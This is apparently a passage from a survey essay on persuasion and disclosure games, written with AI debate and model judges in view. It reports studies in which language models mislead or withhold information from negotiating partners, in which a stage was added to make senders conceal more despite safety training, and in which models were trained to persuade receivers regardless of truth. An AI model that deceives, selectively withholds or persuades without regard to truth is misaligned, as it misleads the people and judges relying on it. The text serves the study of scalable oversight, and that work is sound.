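A bias of 0.12 is a milder conflict of interest than that of a debater who wants to win regardless of the truth. The conflict is sharper in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), in which language models bargained as buyers and sellers, and one side knew something the other didn't. Another language model rated the informed side's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant lying outright. Average scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26, because the informed models rarely lied but often misled their opponents or withheld useful information. Their opponents scored 2.25 to 2.69 for credulity, on a scale where 2 is neutral. When each side knew only its own price, the OpenAI and Anthropic models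 became slightly sceptical, scoring 1.44 to 1.81. These ratings are weaker evidence than a comparison with a calculated equilibrium, but they suggest that models' openness in the number game doesn't carry over to negotiation.

### Paying to check a claim

Most real disputes mix claims that a judge can check with claims that nobody can. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, built a game with both kinds of claim, called MixTalk. In one version, a seller writes an advertisement for a used car with 12 attributes, six of which the buyer can check. Each attribute the seller mentions slightly lowers its payoff, and a lie exposed by a check lowers it more. The buyer can make only a few checks, each of which lowers the buyer's own payoff, and then estimates all 12 attributes. A larger version has 24 attributes, and other versions concern job applications and insurance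 claims.

Five untrained models played one another in both roles, with payoffs ranging from −1 to 1. Nobody can calculate the equilibrium of a game with free-text messages, so Mahmud and colleagues compared each model with whichever of the five did best in the same round. A model's *regret* is its average shortfall from that best result, measured against the opponent for which the shortfall was largest.

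| Model | Regret as sender | Regret as receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.17 | 0.86 |

This benchmark could be too low, because there may be better replies that none of the five models found, or too high, because choosing the winner of each round afterwards also rewards luck.

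GPT-4.1-mini did badly as a receiver even though its estimates were about as accurate as the others'. In the smaller game, it spent two to four times as much on checks. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the better senders were largely the worse receivers, but this holds only if GPT-4.1-mini, the weakest in both roles, is left out. Across all five models, the published ratings for the two roles have a correlation close to zero.

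In the most useful test for debate, Mahmud and colleagues changed only the rules, rerunning the game in two forms with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. In the cheap-talk form, the sender could make claims without penalty and nobody could check them. Grok invented and exaggerated much more. In the disclosure form, the receiver saw the true value of every attribute that Grok mentioned. Grok stopped making things up and left out unfavourable attributes instead. The receiver was most accurate with disclosure and least accurate with cheap talk.

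An untrained model therefore changed its tactics in the direction economic theory predicts. It still withheld some information, whereas a sender facing a fully sceptical receiver would disclose everything. This may be partly because disclosure carried a cost, since Mahmud and colleagues mention making claims free only in the cheap-talk form. The comparison also involved just one pair of models.

The researchers then tried to improve Grok as a receiver by adding advice to its prompt about how often the best receivers had checked each attribute. In the larger game, its regret fell by 24 per cent and its payoff rose by 6.5 per cent. Most of the gain came from checking less, and its estimates did not become more accurate. Better instructions can bring a model judge closer to the best observed play without making it better at interpreting the sender.

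### Silence as bad news

Unravelling depends on receivers treating silence as a bad sign, and many people don't do this enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which senders could report information truthfully or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, so withholding was a sensible response.

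In the software example, feedback can restore unravelling. Suppose the judge believes Alice's silence means 2.2 passes on average. Alice then hides logs with one or two passes, and the programs she is silent about pass only 1.5 tests on average. If the judge learns the true number after each round, the estimate after silence will fall towards 1.5, and unravelling will resume. Without feedback, the judge's mistake can last indefinitely.

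MixTalk has the closest comparable measurement for language models. Its *pessimism* score takes the prior average of each omitted attribute minus the receiver's estimate of it, weights the result by the attribute's importance, and sums over all omissions. A score of zero means that the receiver assumed average values for the omitted attributes, as if the omissions carried no information. In the smaller game, all five models were slightly pessimistic, with scores from 0.03 to 0.10. In the larger game, where senders left out at least half of the attributes by weight, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini scored between −0.02 and 0.

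These scores suggest that model receivers draw only weak conclusions from silence, much like inexperienced people. They don't show how pessimistic an ideal receiver would have been. A seller who pays for each claim may omit a good but unimportant attribute to save money. Attributes are also correlated, so an impressive claim about the engine can reasonably raise the estimate for a part the seller doesn't mention. A cleaner experiment would make disclosure free, give the sender a single number to reveal or hide, and compare the receiver's estimate after silence with the true average of the hidden numbers.

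### Committing to a signal

Commitment should make a prosecutor less informative if the judge can verify messages, and more informative if the judge can't. In the courtroom example, a prosecutor who always has proof of either guilt or innocence must reveal everything to a sceptical judge. With commitment, the prosecutor can promise never to show proof of guilt, and to show proof of innocence for only four out of seven innocent defendants. Silence then has the same effect on the judge as the result pointing to guilt in Kamenica and Gentzkow's investigation, so the judge learns less than without commitment.

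If the prosecutor can prove nothing, commitment has the opposite effect, because it replaces uninformative messages with the same partial signal. In theory, therefore, whether the judge can verify the messages makes no difference once the sender can commit.

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested these predictions with people in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*. On the whole, commitment changed behaviour in the predicted directions. But some senders acted as though they could not commit, which the researchers call *commitment blindness*. They revealed too much when receivers could verify their messages and too little when receivers couldn't. Verification therefore mattered more than the theory predicts.

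*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned three textbook problems into conversations for language models. In one, a professor writes recommendation letters for students, a third of whom are strong. The professor gains 1 for every student an employer hires. The employer gains 1 for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one. The professor's best rule is to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones. Half of the recommended students are then strong, so the employer is just willing to hire them. The other two problems were the prosecutor example and a game about where police should patrol a road.

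The researchers optimised the models' prompts instead of their weights. In each round, a language model suggested new instructions for the sender and the receiver, such as a change of tone. A program then calculated which mixture of instructions each side should use against the other. To represent commitment, the researchers copied the important parts of the sender's instructions into the receiver's prompt.

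When they also sorted every message into one of two types, such as "recommend" and "don't recommend", the results came close to the known solutions. Their measure of how much a player could still gain by switching strategy fell to about 0.1 after ten rounds. The results were slightly further from the known solutions when the messages remained ordinary text.

This shows that repeated optimisation can move language models towards a persuasion equilibrium, but the result depended partly on the method. The sender's objective penalised recommendations that the receiver would do better to ignore, and results changed considerably without this penalty. Removing commitment had little effect on how often senders lied, although in theory it should have made the letters worthless. Li, Lin and colleagues suggest that a sender's need for a good reputation may have replaced commitment. Alternatively, the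 receiver may have learned the sender's rule anyway, because its prompt was optimised against the sender's.

Safety training made the models less likely to hide information, so the researchers added a stage in which the sender revised its message to conceal more. This sped up the search but hardly changed the final result. In a harder version, the same receiver played the sender repeatedly and remembered earlier rounds. Lying rose, then fell as the receiver began to punish it, and settled at a fairly low level. Nobody knows the equilibrium of that version, so there is no benchmark for these results.

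General reasoning ability also seems to matter. *Information Bargaining* (2025) describes a test of five models on 62 persuasion problems with known theoretical answers. Only two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, matched the theory closely enough for the researchers to use them in further experiments.

### Training a sender to persuade

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained one language model, the sender, to persuade another, the receiver, to support a claim. The claims came from collections of human arguments, including debates on Reddit. The receiver gave its opinion on a scale from 1 to 7, and the sender's reward was the rise in that score. Training changed only the sender's weights.

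Over three rounds of argument, Llama-3.2-3B raised the score by an average of 0.21 points before training and 0.38 after. Training also increased its effect on receivers that weren't used in training, from 1.34 to 1.67 points with Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to as much as 0.87 with Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, raised the original receiver's score by 1.27 points without training for this game.

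When senders had a single message, the choice of receiver mattered more than the choice of sender. Seven untrained senders raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 0.01 to 0.23 points, while DeepSeek-R1 raised Mistral's score by 1.48 points and even the untrained Llama-3.2-3B raised it by 1.21. A developer who measured only win rates could easily conclude that a debater is persuasive when the judge is just easy to persuade.

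Cheng and You tested a general prediction rather than calculating the best possible signal for each claim. The prediction is that persuasion works best on receivers with intermediate opinions, because committed opponents won't change their decision and supporters don't need to. Persuasion was most effective at medium to high initial confidence, which only partly fits the prediction.

A Bayesian's posteriors average out to the prior, which gives us a rough benchmark for the sender's gains. Suppose the receiver reports the whole number nearest to its average opinion. If that average is 3.4, it reports 3, and a sender could raise the report to 4 by pushing the average just past 3.5. But rounding can add at most half a point to the final score and take at most half a point from the initial one, so the sender's average gain can't exceed one point. DeepSeek-R1's three-round gains of 1.27 points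 with Llama-3.1-8B and 1.81 with Mistral are larger than that, so these receivers don't look like the ones in a Bayesian persuasion model. Either they didn't allow for the sender's motives, or their initial opinions were systematically too low, or both.

Forty-five human participants read 149 of these conversations and rated the receiver's reactions. They generally judged the changes in Llama-3.1-8B's beliefs to be reasonable in direction and size. A receiver can react plausibly to each argument and still give too little weight to the fact that all the arguments come from one side.

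Training included no reward for truth and no opponent to expose bad arguments, so the result is not evidence that persuasive senders become more informative. It shows only that reinforcement learning can find messages that sway a fixed receiver. In a debate, those messages could be good evidence or misleading tricks.

### How model receivers update their beliefs

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the receiver's reasoning more directly. It used records of trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A program playing the prosecution revealed the evidence in three parts, and a language model playing the court gave its belief and verdict after each part.

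In trials where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the researchers could estimate what a Bayesian would believe. Without special instructions, the large models' beliefs correlated moderately with these estimates, and the small models' beliefs correlated less. The estimates depend on another model's ratings of the strength of each piece of evidence, but human ratings largely agreed with that model's ratings.

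The models also convicted more often when they saw the evidence most favourable to conviction first, even when instructed to apply Bayes' rule. With those instructions, GPT-5 convicted 87 per cent of defendants after the first part of the evidence in this order, and 22 per cent after the first part in the reverse order. This difference isn't itself evidence of bias, because the two groups of receivers had seen different evidence by then, and a Bayesian's verdicts should match across the two orders only once all the evidence is in. Cheng and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a tendency to discount late evidence that contradicts an early impression. But they also report that conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, which doesn't obviously fit that interpretation.

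They also asked whether models could imitate the ways in which people depart from Bayes' rule. A common description, due to Grether, is

$$\text{posterior odds} = (\text{likelihood ratio})^{\beta} \times (\text{prior odds})^{\alpha}$$

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one possibility than under the other. Bayes' rule has α = β = 1, and β below 1 means underreacting to evidence. For example, one irregular payment drawn at random from the ledger has a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves a Bayesian from even odds to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. With β = 0.5, the odds rise only to √3 to 1, or about 63 per cent.

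Another rule produces under-reaction by moving the Bayesian posterior part of the way back towards a fixed belief, such as the prior:

$$\text{belief} = \chi \times \text{fixed belief} + (1-\chi) \times \text{Bayesian posterior}$$

When instructed to follow this under-reaction rule, GPT-5 convicted 26 per cent of defendants after the strongest evidence and Claude Sonnet 4 convicted 37 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for both models under Bayes' rule. GPT-OSS-120B barely responded to the instruction, convicting 97.5 per cent of defendants under this rule and 93.5 per cent under Bayes' rule. These figures measure how well models follow an instruction to under-react, so they don't show that models under-react by default.

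Such rules partly describe real courts. The researchers fitted Grether's formula to verdicts in 56,623 cases from 446 court sessions. Stronger models that used the fitted values matched the real verdicts roughly 4.7 to 9.1 per cent better than models that had only a description of a judge's personality.

Training can also bring a model's beliefs closer to a chosen rule. Cheng and colleagues rewarded three small models for stating the belief that a given formula implied. On new settings of the formulas, the models' average error fell by 26.5 per cent. Qwen-2.5-7B's error fell from 27 to 17 percentage points. This is encouraging for building a more Bayesian judge, but the reward requires a known correct belief, which nobody can supply in a debate about an unfamiliar question. The judge would also have to learn how the debaters select their evidence.

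The researchers also trained senders, and those that practised on receivers with various biases changed beliefs 2.5 to 12 per cent more than those that practised only on Bayesian receivers, even when the new receiver was GPT-5-mini. Training debaters with a variety of judges might therefore make them better at persuading unfamiliar judges, whether or not the debaters are right.

### From one sender to two debaters

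Milgrom and Roberts expect a second, opposed sender to most help receivers who aren't suspicious of omissions. If models do infer too little from omissions, debate should beat consultancy whenever the opponent can show what the first debater left out. The games described here can't test this, because each has only one sender. A version of MixTalk with a second sender who wants low estimates would test it directly, especially if the researchers compared receivers who had learned to be suspicious of omissions with receivers who hadn't.

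The games are also much simpler than most debates. The truth is a single number, one of two verdicts or a list of up to 24 attributes, whereas a judge of a long research project may not even know which omissions are possible. The prompts also often explain the game by giving the payoffs, and sometimes the sender's rule or the number of intervals in the equilibrium. The reasoning models in the cheap-talk experiment named equilibrium intervals only when the prompt pointed them towards the theory. A debater in training gets no such explanation and has to learn from its rewards what the judge will believe.
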